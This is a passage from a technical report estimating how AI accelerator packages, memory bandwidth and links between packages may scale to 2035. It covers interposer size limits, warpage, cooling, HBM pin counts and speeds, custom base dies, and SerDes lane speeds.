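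TSMC's dates can also slip. In April 2025, TSMC (2025) planned volume production of SoW-X, its system on wafer with memory, for 2027, but a year later it gave the date as 2029. TSMC dates the 14-reticle package to 2028, but *台積電先進封裝加速進擊 多家AI客戶良率穩定超過98%*, an August 2026 report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, quotes TSMC's packaging chief, Jun He, as expecting it in 2029.

### What limits further growth

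Interposers are cut from round wafers 300 millimetres across, and large rectangles fit badly into a circle. A wafer holds only seven Rubin-sized interposers, and in some cases as few as four, according to TrendForce. Seven cover 47% of the wafer's area. The largest square that fits in the circle has sides of 212 millimetres, so a two-by-two grid fits only if each interposer is no larger than about 13 reticles. At 14 reticles, a manufacturer must either use an awkward staggered layout or accept two or three interposers per wafer.

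Rectangular panels waste less area than round wafers. A square panel with 300-millimetre sides could hold a two-by-two grid of interposers of 26 reticles each. TSMC's version, CoPoS, has a pilot line and could ramp up in 2028 or 2029. But Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that TSMC doesn't expect panels to replace CoWoS soon for the largest processors, and that wafer-based packaging can scale to 58 very large dies. If those were all 800-square-millimetre compute dies, they would cover two-thirds of a wafer, so 58 is best read as an upper limit.

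Interposers need stitching too when a wiring layer is larger than the scanner's field, because the layer then takes several exposures that must line up. This problem is easing because interposer wires are hundreds of times coarser than a chip's finest features. TSMC's CoWoS-L avoids it by making most of the wiring in an organic layer and embedding small pieces of silicon only where dies need dense connections. Ahmad and colleagues report that, at the 2026 conference, the lithography company Ushio printed wires 1.5 micrometres wide over an 18-reticle field in one exposure.

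Warpage is harder to avoid. Silicon expands less than the organic substrate when heated, so the assembly bends as it passes through the soldering oven and cools. The optical-chip company Lightmatter measured 59 micrometres of bending at 260 °C, enough to threaten the solder joints, in a module whose silicon interposer covers only about 2.5 reticles. A magnetic fixture that held the substrate flat brought the electrical assembly yield above 95%. Two packaging companies measured 30% to 40% less bending in substrates with a glass core, but these crack at the edges, and Ahmad and colleagues don't consider them ready for volume production.

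The substrate must also grow with the interposer. TSMC expects a 9.5-reticle package to need a substrate of 120 by 150 millimetres. At the same ratio of substrate to interposer area, a 14-reticle package would need one about 160 millimetres square. Jun He expects these substrates to be in short supply for the next few years, so customers are buying them from several suppliers. Substrates from different suppliers bend and conduct heat differently, which leaves less room for error in assembly. He also said that above three reticles, a package interacts much more strongly with the circuit board, cooling and frame around it, so testing parts separately is no longer enough.

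Assembly losses compound as packages gain parts. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages with several dies, includes both failed bonds and misplaced dies. If Rubin's ten main parts (two dies and eight memory stacks) can be assembled with a 98% yield, thirty parts with the same loss per part would have a 94% yield. About one package in 17 would fail, and each failure would waste ten good dies and twenty good memory stacks. Production would still be feasible at that yield, but each failure costs more as packages grow.

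### Intel's bridges and whole-wafer chips

Intel's EMIB method replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under the gaps between dies, so the size of a round wafer doesn't limit the package. The newest version, EMIB-T, adds vertical wires through the bridges to deliver power. Ahmad and colleagues call it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages and expect Google to use it in a future TPU. Intel's figures, reported by TrendForce, are more than 6 reticles today, more than 8 by the end of 2026 and more than 12 by 2028. The reported yield is lower, at about 90% against TSMC's 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*).

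At the conference Intel showed a test package of 240 by 240 millimetres, equal to 67 reticles. Intel's figure is the area of the entire package, while TSMC's 14 reticles refer only to the interposer. Measured the same way as Intel's, TSMC's 9.5-reticle product would be 21 reticles, because its substrate covers 18,000 square millimetres. Intel's test package is about three times that size, but the sample on display was severely warped. Intel has so far validated its finest EMIB-T connections on packages with two reticles of silicon and aims to certify them at 4.5 reticles by the end of 2026.

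Cerebras went furthest by not cutting the wafer into separate dies. Its WSE-3 is a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres, the area of about 54 reticles. Wires cross the gaps between dies, where a saw would normally cut, so neighbouring dies can exchange data as if they were one. By the Poisson formula, the chance of a chip this size having no defects is about one in 10^20.

Cerebras limits the damage from defects by using tiny cores and flexible wiring. Each core measures about 0.05 square millimetres, against about 6 for an H100 core, so a defect destroys much less silicon. Kundu and colleagues expect 46 defects on the wafer, which would disable at most 2.2 square millimetres of cores. For a wafer of H100s, they calculate 59 defects and a loss of 361 square millimetres, which is still only 0.6% of the silicon in those H100s. The main benefit of the small cores is that the chip can route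 around a defect anywhere on the wafer.

Cerebras' *100x Defect Tolerance* reports 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are active. The 70,000 spare cores are about 1,500 times the expected number of defects. Presumably most of them cover clustered defects, slow cores and faults in the wiring. Cerebras uses 93% of its cores and NVIDIA uses 92% of the H100's, so the two designs leave nearly the same share unused.

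TSMC's system on wafer reaches a similar size by reassembling tested dies. Tesla built its wafer-scale training chip the same way, according to the survey *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023). This approach keeps defects under control but provides less bandwidth between dies than Cerebras' uncut wafer. It also leaves room for HBM, which the WSE-3 lacks.

Cerebras shows that a 50-reticle processor is possible despite the limits of yield and reticle size. Price is a bigger obstacle. Kundu and colleagues estimate that a Cerebras system costs $2 million to $3 million, and they find that NVIDIA's B200 provides about three times as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt and dollar.

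### Power and heat

In 2026 TSMC tested how much heat it could remove from a GPU-like package with a 3.3-reticle interposer, four heated dies and eight memory stacks. The conventional design had a metal lid over the dies and a cold plate on top, and a second design left out the lid. In a third, coolant flowed between tiny pillars formed on the back of the dies. Ahmad and colleagues report the results in kilowatts. Dividing these by the heaters' area, about half the interposer or 1,400 square millimetres, gives the heat removed per square millimetre.

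| Cooling | Heat removed (kW) | Watts per mm² of heated silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Lid and cold plate | 1.9–2.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Cold plate without lid | 2.5–3.0 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Coolant between silicon pillars, 4 litres per minute | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Coolant between silicon pillars, 8 litres per minute | 5.3 | 3.7 |

The first two rows are for flows of 1 to 2 litres per minute. Pumping faster than 4 litres per minute doesn't cool those designs any better, because the thermal paste between the silicon and the metal then limits cooling.

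Real chips would probably do worse than these results suggest, because they have hot spots, whereas TSMC's heaters spread the heat evenly. SemiAnalysis had earlier thought that more than one watt per square millimetre was infeasible for Rubin CPX. Microsoft ran a more realistic test by etching channels into a working NVIDIA GH200. This halved the package's resistance to heat flow, which would allow about twice the power at the same temperature. Over six months, Microsoft recorded nine possible clogs in about 4,370 observations.

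Adding dies side by side does not raise the heat per square millimetre, so the same cooling method keeps working if coolant flow grows with the area. Newer processes shouldn't raise it much either. TSMC promises that A14 will use up to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed and fit over 20% more logic in the same area. Together, those figures mean about 16% less heat per square millimetre, unless designers use the power savings to raise clock speeds.

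Heat limits the stacking of compute dies. Two layers that each produce 1.5 watts per square millimetre need 3 watts per square millimetre of cooling through the same surface. That is more than either cold-plate design removed, so two full-speed compute layers need coolant inside the silicon. The estimates below therefore count only one layer of compute.

Total power is a separate problem. At 1.5 watts per square millimetre, ten 800-square-millimetre dies produce 12 kilowatts. A single unit can be cooled at higher power, since the cooling system of Cerebras's WSE-3 removes about 20 kilowatts, but the WSE-3 produces only 0.4 watts per square millimetre. It also needs more than 20,000 amperes. Over 300 voltage regulators deliver this current straight down onto the wafer, because too much voltage would be lost if the current had to travel from the edge to the centre. Cerebras had to invent the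 connector and the assembly machines for this. Makers of 14-reticle packages will face a milder version of the same problem.

### Compute area in 2030 and 2035

The figures below are this report's estimates for the leading AI package on sale each year. They assume 800 square millimetres per compute die, so Rubin's two dies count as 1,600. The power column uses 1.5 watts per square millimetre.

| Case | 2030 | 2035 | 2035 relative to Rubin | Power in 2035 |
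|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,200 mm² (4 dies) | 4,000 mm² (5 dies) | 2.5× | 6 kW |
| Central | 4,800 mm² (6 dies) | 9,600 mm² (12 dies) | 6× | 14 kW |
| High | 9,600 mm² (12 dies) | 19,200 mm² (24 dies) | 12× | 29 kW |

In the low case, the 9.5-reticle package is still the norm in 2030, and warpage, substrates or price then limit packages to 14 reticles with Rubin's mix of compute and memory. This is still slightly faster than the growth in dies per package between 2016 and 2025, which was 8% a year and would give four dies in 2035. That trend is probably too pessimistic, because flagship GPUs had a single die for most of those years and TSMC already builds 5.5-reticle packages with almost no losses.

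In the central case, 14-reticle packages are in use by 2030, a year or two behind TSMC's schedule, and hold slightly more compute than Rubin's proportions would give. By 2035, designers fill packages of more than 14 reticles as densely as TSMC's roadmap suggests. This growth of 22% a year assumes that TSMC achieves its plans about five years late.

The high case assumes that the package TSMC plans for 2029 is available as described in 2030, and that a 40-reticle system on wafer follows by 2035. That system would have room for 24 dies and 64 memory stacks, which would take up about 29,800 of its 34,300 square millimetres. Removing the heat would be harder. The package would draw 29 kilowatts, compared with 20 for the WSE-3, so its dies would have to run at about one watt per square millimetre, and some of the extra silicon would be used to let them run slower and cooler. Racks would change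 in all three cases. Seventy-two packages of the central 2035 size would draw about a megawatt, so a rack would probably hold far fewer.

These multiples apply to performance per package and are a poor guide to performance per dollar, because each extra die costs about as much as the one before and large packages are harder to build. Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages of the 2030s to cost about ten times as much as the high-end ones of the mid-2020s.

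## Estimating memory bandwidth from pin count and pin speed

A larger package speeds up text generation only if its memory bandwidth grows as well, because decode already leaves most of Rubin's arithmetic units idle. Memory bandwidth per package is the product of three numbers:

bandwidth (GB/s) = stacks × data pins per stack × rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

A pin here means one data connection, consisting of a microbump and its wire. JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, specifies 2,048 data pins per HBM4 stack at up to 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each, according to its announcement in Semiconductor Digest. One stack therefore delivers up to 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s, or about 2 TB/s, where the division by 8 converts bits to bytes. The next version, HBM4E, keeps the 2,048 pins, and manufacturers hope to run them at up to 16 Gb/s, which would give 4.1 TB/s per stack.

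The formula also gives pin speed from bandwidth. Rubin gets its 19.2 TB/s from eight stacks, so each stack delivers 2.4 TB/s and each pin runs at 9.4 Gb/s, 17% above the standard. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that NVIDIA first asked for 9 Gb/s, then raised its demand to 10 and later about 11 during 2025. The original 22 TB/s would have needed 10.7 Gb/s per pin. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) describes the reduced figures as final.

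AMD's competing MI455X has 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Hardwareluxx. That capacity matches twelve 36 GB stacks, which would need only 7.6 Gb/s per pin. AMD would then get 21% more bandwidth than Rubin from slower pins by using more stacks.

Published bandwidth figures are worth checking with this formula. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* equates 2,048 pins at 12 Gb/s with 2 TB/s, but the formula gives 3.1 TB/s.

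### Width and speed by generation

The table uses the dates and speeds in the encyclopedia article *High Bandwidth Memory*, except for the speed of HBM3E. The article lists 9.8 Gb/s, but its bandwidth figure matches 9.6, so the table uses 9.6. Siemens (2026), which sells chip-design software, gives a typical range of 9.2 to 9.8 Gb/s.

| Generation | Standard dated | Data pins | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) |
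|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.6 | 1,229 |
| HBM4 | 2025 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 |

*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that HBM gets its bandwidth mainly from its number of wires, which makes up for mediocre pin speeds. For a decade the width stayed at 1,024 pins, and all of the bandwidth growth came from faster pins. HBM4 doubled the width and lowered the standard pin speed below HBM3E's.

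The GB300 and Rubin both have eight memory stacks, so the difference in their bandwidth comes from the number of pins per stack and the speed of each pin. Rubin has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB300 because it has 2.0 times as many pins and each pin is 1.2 times as fast.

### Why a pin cannot simply run faster

A pin sends one bit per time slot. At 8 Gb/s the slot lasts 125 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and at 16 Gb/s it lasts 62.5. Within that slot, the voltage on the wire has to rise or fall far enough for the receiver to tell a 1 from a 0.

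Interposer wires make this hard because they are thin and close together. In a layout by the chip designer Marvell, the wires are 2 micrometres wide with 2-micrometre gaps, and a standard connection to an HBM stack is 6.5 millimetres long. Such a wire weakens fast voltage changes more than slow ones, so sharp steps turn into slopes and part of each bit is still on the wire when the next one arrives. A voltage change in one wire also induces a small change in its neighbours. This crosstalk gets worse as signals speed up and wires move closer together.

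Engineers plot many bits on top of one another to see how much margin remains. The open area in the middle of the plot is called the eye, and the receiver can read a bit reliably only inside it. Loss, leftover signal and crosstalk shrink the eye. Designers reopen it with equalisation, which undoes part of the distortion. For example, a decision feedback equaliser uses the bit it has just read to estimate what that bit left on the wire, then subtracts this estimate from the next bit's signal.

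Ahmad and colleagues report Intel's simulations of an HBM4E link through its EMIB-T bridges. At 12 Gb/s, the eye was open for about 67% of each bit's time slot, or 56 picoseconds. A simple equaliser raised that to 72.5%, or 60 picoseconds. Intel also simulated 12.8, 14 and 16 Gb/s with slightly lower capacitance at the contact pads, and the eye stayed above 60% each time. At 16 Gb/s, 60% of the slot is 37.5 picoseconds, and at 32 Gb/s the entire slot would last about 31 picoseconds.

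The package wiring looks capable of carrying 16 Gb/s per pin, but a simulation doesn't establish that millions of stacks would work at that speed when hot and despite small differences between dies. Rubin's pins run at 9.4 Gb/s.

HBM4's interface circuits need extra supply voltages, and the wires that carry them take up room on the interposer, so the signal wires must be packed more tightly. Thousands of pins switching together also draw surges of current, causing voltage dips that disturb the timing. Intel says that the vertical power wires in its bridges cut the voltage drop by 68% to 80%. It also builds capacitors into the bridges to store charge locally.

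Samsung estimates that on a silicon interposer, HBM4E at 12 Gb/s or more could need twice as many wiring layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2, and expects it to use 86% more power than HBM3E. Since bandwidth at 12 Gb/s would be 2.5 times that of HBM3E, energy per bit would fall by about a quarter. Samsung proposes a design with eight layers, 20% fewer than it estimated. The capacitors fit only on the lowest layer, which is also needed for signals.

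The wiring inside the stack also limits bandwidth. Data travels through vertical wires in the DRAM dies, and Samsung's Sangwook Han explained at the Hot Chips conference that their speed is hard to raise (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory*). Memory makers have added more of these wires instead, which leaves less space for memory cells. Patel and colleagues calculate that an SK hynix DDR4 die, which has no such wires, stores 85% more bits per square millimetre than the company's HBM3.

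### What a wider interface costs

Doubling the number of pins avoids most of the timing problems but uses more silicon, die edge and wiring. Tom's Hardware reports that GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design company, puts one PHY at 11 square millimetres and 6 watts for HBM3E, and at 15 square millimetres and 9 watts for HBM4E. Those increases are small for 2.5 times the bandwidth, but they add up on a large compute die, which carries several PHYs as well as memory controllers, the circuits that schedule reads and writes.

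Ahmad and colleagues estimate that HBM-related circuits take up about 16% of Rubin's GPU die area. On an 800-square-millimetre die that is 128 square millimetres, or 32 for each of four stacks. Han put the controllers at 5% to 10% of an accelerator's area, which is 10 to 20 square millimetres per stack on the same die. Adding GUC's figure of 15 square millimetres for the PHY gives 25 to 35 per stack, which agrees reasonably well with the estimate from Ahmad and colleagues.

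Samsung's HBM4 base die measures 11 by 12.8 millimetres, and its PHY is a little over 8 millimetres long and 4 deep. These dimensions fit the earlier explanation of why estimates of the edge length a stack needs range from 8 to 15 millimetres.

At the same density, a 4,096-pin interface would need 16 millimetres of edge, more than the width of the stack. Two such interfaces would just fit along the 33-millimetre side of a full-sized die. The pin count could therefore double once more without denser connections, but this would leave almost no spare edge. It would also double the number of signal wires on an interposer that, by Samsung's estimate, already needs twice as many layers as it did for HBM3E.

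### Stacks per compute die

A Rubin GPU has eight memory stacks and two compute dies, or four stacks per die. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reports the same counts. NVIDIA gives a total of 12 chips per GPU, and the other two are presumably the small dies for input and output.

TSMC plans a 14-reticle package with about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks, or only about two memory stacks per die. Tom's Hardware counts 20 compute dies in the same package but describes them as stacked. If they are stacked in pairs, they take up ten places. There would then be only one memory stack per compute die if both layers did arithmetic.

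The number of memory stacks per die drops from four to two because of how the dies are arranged. Rubin's dies sit in a single row, so each has both long edges free, with room for two stacks on each edge. A single row of ten dies would be too long, so they sit in two rows of five. One long edge of every die then faces the other row and has to carry links between dies. That leaves one long edge per die for memory, or 20 stacks in total.

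With half as many stacks per die, each stack must deliver twice the bandwidth to keep Rubin's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic. Rubin's memory supplies 9.6 TB/s per die, so two stacks would have to supply 4.8 TB/s each, or 18.8 Gb/s per pin on 2,048 pins. HBM4E at 16 Gb/s would reach 85% of that. The 4.8 TB/s figure assumes that a future die does no more arithmetic than one of Rubin's. If denser transistors let it do 50% more, each stack would need to supply 7.2 TB/s.

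*When Compute Outruns I/O* (Sandoval-Pichardo and Lowman, 2026) makes the same point without numbers. Both authors work for Synopsys, which sells interface designs and so has an interest in the conclusion, but it follows from the arithmetic anyway. The alternative is the package with five compute dies and 20 stacks, which keeps Rubin's ratio.

### Custom base dies and narrower links

The JEDEC standard fixes the interface between the memory stack and the compute die so that any maker's stacks work with any chip. Several companies now plan to keep the standard DRAM dies but put their own base die underneath, which lets them choose a different interface.

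Marvell's example uses 1,024 lanes at 32 Gb/s, which gives 4.1 TB/s, the same bandwidth as 2,048 pins at 16 Gb/s. Each lane can run twice as fast because the wires are 1.5 millimetres long instead of 6.5 and lose less signal. Marvell says the design cuts the area of HBM circuits on the compute die by about 60%. On Rubin that would free roughly 10% of each die, or 77 square millimetres.

Samsung proposes something similar, replacing the 8 by 4 millimetre PHY with a link block of 8.5 by 1.5 millimetres. This cuts the area by 60% but doesn't shorten the edge, so the compute die gains room for arithmetic but not for more stacks. *Beyond Host-Side Control* models a denser link that would also free edge, but that link is a research proposal.

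NVIDIA's version, NVHBM, moves the memory controller into the stack. NVIDIA claims up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, up to 15% less memory power and up to 67% less area for the PHY and its supporting circuits. If standard HBM4E runs at 12 to 16 Gb/s per pin, NVHBM with the full 30% gain would deliver 4.0 to 5.3 TB/s per stack, about what a package with two stacks per die needs.

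NVIDIA's claim of 25% to 30% more silicon for compute is harder to believe. Memory circuits occupy 16% of the Rubin die. Cutting that area by 67% would free 11% of the die and give everything else 13% more room. For any further gain, the compute die would have to grow into freed space on the package, which a die already at the reticle limit can't do.

Almost nobody can buy NVHBM yet, and the one named customer hasn't said which chip will use it (Amir 2026, *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*). NVIDIA has said that Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin, will use custom HBM.

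Moving circuits into the base die also moves their heat there, directly under DRAM, which tolerates heat poorly. Samsung's remedy is a block of material that carries heat up and out of the stack. The company says a block covering more than half of the PHY can lower the peak temperature by over 35%. According to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC konkretisiert die Fertigung der Base Dies*, TSMC's drawings of HBM5 include a dummy die for the same purpose.

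JEDEC has also standardised a much narrower interface, SPHBM4, with 512 pins. Matching HBM4's 2 TB/s would take 32 Gb/s per pin. Shilov (2026) reports in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs* that the narrow link lets manufacturers mount the memory on an organic substrate without an expensive interposer. This could help packages hold more stacks, since they would no longer compete with compute dies for interposer area, but it does not increase the bandwidth of each stack.

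### Memory on top of the compute die, or inside it

Samsung also plans to avoid the shoreline by stacking DRAM directly on the processor, a design it calls zHBM. Han projects that moving data would take 70% less power than with HBM5. Samsung also models a system with 2.3 times the bandwidth of one with four HBM4E stacks, with memory using about 100 watts less. With HBM4E at 12 to 16 Gb/s per pin, that would be 28 to 38 TB/s. If such a system serves one compute die, this is three to four times the bandwidth of a Rubin die.

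Heat is the obstacle, as it was for stacking compute dies. Samsung is aiming for only about four DRAM layers, compared with 12 or 16 in ordinary HBM. Five stacks with the footprint of Samsung's base die would fit on an 800-square-millimetre die. With 4-GB layers, they would hold 80 GB, compared with the 144 GB beside each Rubin die. A chip with zHBM would therefore probably need a second, slower memory for large models.

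Samsung gave no date, and the idea doesn't seem to be a priority elsewhere either. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC once planned a special base die for bonding HBM4 directly onto logic, but that neither TSMC nor its partners mentioned it at TSMC's European forum in late 2025.

The other way to avoid the pins is to keep data in SRAM on the compute die. Wccftech gives 500 MB of SRAM and 150 TB/s for the Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that NVIDIA offers alongside Rubin. That is almost eight times Rubin's memory bandwidth but less than 1/500 of its capacity. The 100-billion-weight model from the roofline examples would need 200 of these chips to hold its weights, and more for any key-value caches.

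NVIDIA puts the chips in separate racks next to Rubin racks and projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. HBM still supplies the capacity, so chips with large SRAM are better treated as a separate product than as a reason to raise the forecast for HBM packages.

### KAIST's roadmap and the manufacturers' plans

The longest public roadmap for HBM comes from a laboratory at KAIST, a South Korean research university. The table shows its main figures as reported in Mujtaba's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed Including HBM4, HBM5, HBM6, HBM7 & HBM8*. The energy column is power divided by bandwidth.

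| Generation | Year | Data pins | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Power per stack (W) | Energy per bit (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2 | 75 | 4.7 |
| HBM5 | 2029 | 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 100 | 3.1 |
| HBM6 | 2032 | 4,096 | 16 | 8 | 120 | 1.9 |
| HBM7 | not given | 8,192 | 24 | 24 | 160 | 0.8 |
| HBM8 | 2038 | 16,384 | 32 | 64 | 180 | 0.4 |

If the generations are evenly spaced, HBM7 would arrive around 2035. Using the table's 24 TB/s as a forecast requires two large assumptions, that energy per bit falls almost sixfold in nine years and that there is room for 8,192 pins. At the density of Samsung's HBM4 PHY, the pins for a single stack would take up 32 millimetres, the whole long side of a compute die. HBM8 would need twice that, but the roadmap pairs it with memory stacked directly on the GPU, which would remove the edge problem. The problem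 remains for HBM7, which keeps its stacks beside the compute dies.

The roadmap is research, and some of it is already out of date. It lists HBM4E at 10 Gb/s per pin and 2.5 TB/s per stack, but in June 2026 SK hynix showed an HBM4E stack rated at 4 TB/s (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). KAIST's package totals also don't always match its per-stack figures. It lists 1,024 TB/s for a package with 32 HBM7 stacks, but 32 stacks at 24 TB/s make 768 TB/s.

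The manufacturers' plans don't go as far, but they rely more on pin speed. Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects HBM4E to reach 16 Gb/s with a base die on its older N12 process. For HBM5, TSMC is planning 32 Gb/s or more, with a base die on the newer N3P process, whose transistors it rates as 2.2 times as fast. At 32 Gb/s, 2,048 pins would provide 8.2 TB/s.

Samsung is aiming for twice the performance of HBM4E, which also comes to 8.2 TB/s if HBM4E runs at 16 Gb/s per pin. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* suggests Samsung may use a 4,096-bit interface to do this, so the two companies may reach the same bandwidth in different ways.

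TSMC also expects a 2029 package with 24 HBM5E stacks to have up to 34 times the bandwidth of eight HBM3 stacks, Tom's Hardware reports. Eight HBM3 stacks deliver 6.6 TB/s, so the target is up to about 223 TB/s, or 9.3 TB/s per stack. The 2029 date looks early, because SK hynix's own roadmap puts HBM5 and HBM5E between 2029 and 2031, according to a headline accompanying Mujtaba's article. TSMC's packaging roadmap, by contrast, pairs HBM5 with its 2027 interposer.

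TSMC's figures also suggest that power will remain a problem. Its efficiency measure, bandwidth divided by energy per bit, rises from 1.5 for HBM4E to 2.9 for HBM5. If the number of pins stays the same, bandwidth doubles, which accounts for the entire improvement. Energy per bit would then hardly change, whereas KAIST projects that it will fall by a third with each of the next two generations or so.

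Manufacturers' bandwidth targets can be too low or too high. NVIDIA's target for Rubin rose from 13 TB/s in March 2025 to 20.5 TB/s that September and 22 TB/s in January 2026, according to TechRadar, but the final figure was 19.2 TB/s. The first target was 32% below the final figure, and the last was 15% above it.

### Memory bandwidth per package in 2035

The manufacturers' plans stop around 2031, so the figures below are this report's own estimates. They are for the same three packages, with 5, 12 and 24 compute dies, as the estimates of compute area.

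| Case | Stacks | Bandwidth per stack (TB/s) | Bandwidth per package (TB/s) | Relative to Rubin | Memory power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 4.1 | 80 | 4× | 2 |
| Central | 24 | 8.2 | 200 | 10× | 3–5 |
| High | 64 | 8.2 | 520 | 27× | 8–13 |

In the low case, stacks reach only the 16 Gb/s planned for HBM4E. That would happen if faster pins proved unreliable in volume, or if buyers found HBM5 too expensive. Price could also limit the number of stacks. According to another Wccftech headline, the research firm Bernstein warns that HBM4 prices will triple to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, 20 stacks of 64 GB would cost about $68,000.

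Like the central estimate of compute area, the central case assumes that TSMC's 2029 package is delayed by five years. Its 8.2 TB/s per stack could come from 2,048 pins at 32 Gb/s each, which would need very short wires or better equalisation, or from 4,096 pins at 16 Gb/s, which would use up the remaining edge. Either seems achievable by 2035. Doing both would give 16 TB/s per stack, but the power would be hard to manage.

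The high case gets its extra bandwidth from more stacks and does not also assume faster ones, because memory power is already high. The low end of its power range uses KAIST's figure of 120 watts per 8-TB/s stack. The high end uses about 200 watts, which assumes that energy per bit stops falling at KAIST's figure for HBM5. At 200 watts each, 64 stacks would add 13 kilowatts to a package whose compute dies already draw up to 29 kilowatts. Memory stacked on the compute dies could reach a similar bandwidth with less power. If zHBM gave each of the central case's 12 dies 28 to 38 TB/s, the package would have 340 to 450 TB/s.

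The central estimate implies that memory bandwidth per package will grow about 30% a year, down from 39% a year between the P100 of 2016 and Rubin. Bandwidth rose 26-fold over that period, and extending the 39% rate would give about 370 TB/s in 2035. But most of the rise came from pin speed. The P100 had four stacks with pins at about 1.4 Gb/s, so a factor of 2 came from the number of stacks, 2 from interface width and 6.6 from pin speed. Another 6.6-fold increase in pin speed would mean 62 Gb/s per pin, nearly twice the fastest rate in any of the plans above. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips is growing more than fourfold a year, but that figure mostly reflects how many chips companies buy.

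In the central case, memory bandwidth grows tenfold while compute area grows sixfold. Arithmetic throughput per square millimetre can therefore rise by a factor of 1.7 before the package has less memory bandwidth per operation than Rubin.

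## Estimating bandwidth between packages

Faster memory helps only with data that a package already holds, and the largest models don't fit in one package. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) studies an 840-billion-weight variant of the open model DeepSeek R1. Even at 4 bits each, those weights take up 420 GB, while a Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory. Operators therefore split such models across many GPUs.

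Tensor parallelism splits each weight matrix across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own piece, and the GPUs then add their partial results. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token uses only a few. Expert parallelism places these experts on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel to their experts and the results have to travel back. Both methods send data between GPUs at every layer.

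### How a SerDes lane works

An HBM stack sends data over 2,048 fairly slow pins, and a clock signal on its own wire sets when the receiver reads them. This works only if every wire delays its signal by nearly the same amount, which is very hard to arrange over a metre of cable, as Finn explains in *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*. Links between packages use fewer, faster wires instead, and the receiver works out the timing from the data signal itself.

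lane speed = symbols per second × bits per symbol

A symbol is one voltage held for one time slot. Two possible voltages give one bit per symbol, and the four used in a scheme called PAM4 give two. A 224 Gb/s lane, the fastest class in current accelerators, sends 112 billion PAM4 symbols per second. The signal changes fastest when high and low symbols alternate. Each cycle then takes two symbols, so the wire must carry frequencies up to 56 GHz.

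Cables, like interposer wires, weaken high frequencies more than low ones. Fast-changing current flows mostly in a thin layer at the surface of the copper, which raises the resistance, and the insulation absorbs more of the signal. Every 10 decibels (dB) of loss divides the power by ten. Marvell and the cable maker Luxshare ran 224 Gb/s lanes over 2.5 metres of copper with a loss of 48 dB, so about 1/63,000 of the power arrived.

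The receiver restores the signal by equalisation, as HBM links do, but it has far more loss to undo. Boosting the weak high frequencies also boosts the noise, and PAM4 is more sensitive to noise because its voltage levels are only a third as far apart as in two-level signalling. According to Finn, PAM4 links tolerate about one wrong bit in 10,000 and send extra bits so that the receiver can correct the errors, which adds delay.

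### Why each doubling costs reach or energy

Doubling the symbol rate doubles the highest frequency in the signal. Loss in the copper grows roughly with the square root of frequency, and loss in the insulation grows in proportion to it, so each metre of cable loses 1.4 to 2 times as many decibels. If the circuits can't tolerate more total loss, the cable has to be 30% to 50% shorter. The targets set by the OIF, an industry body that writes specifications for these links, follow that pattern, with 3 metres of copper cable at 56 Gb/s, 2 metres at 112 and 1 metre at 224 (OIF, 2026).

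The alternative is to tolerate more loss, which requires stronger transmitters and more signal processing, and therefore uses more energy per bit. Marvell's 2.5-metre demonstration shows that good cables and circuits can exceed the 1-metre target.

NVIDIA has raised its link bandwidth mostly by making each lane faster. The table uses Finn's figures, except for Rubin's bandwidth, which is NVIDIA's current figure. Bandwidths are totals for both directions.

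| GPU | Year | Gb/s per wire pair | Voltage levels | Bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 20 | 2 | 0.16 |
| V100 | 2017 | 25 | 2 | 0.3 |
| A100 | 2020 | 50 | 2 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 2022 | 100 | 4 | 0.9 |
| B200 | 2024 | 200 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 200 each way at once | 4 | 3.0 |

224 Gb/s-class lanes are listed as 200 Gb/s because they carry roughly that much data. Bandwidth per GPU rose 19-fold in ten years, or 34% a year.

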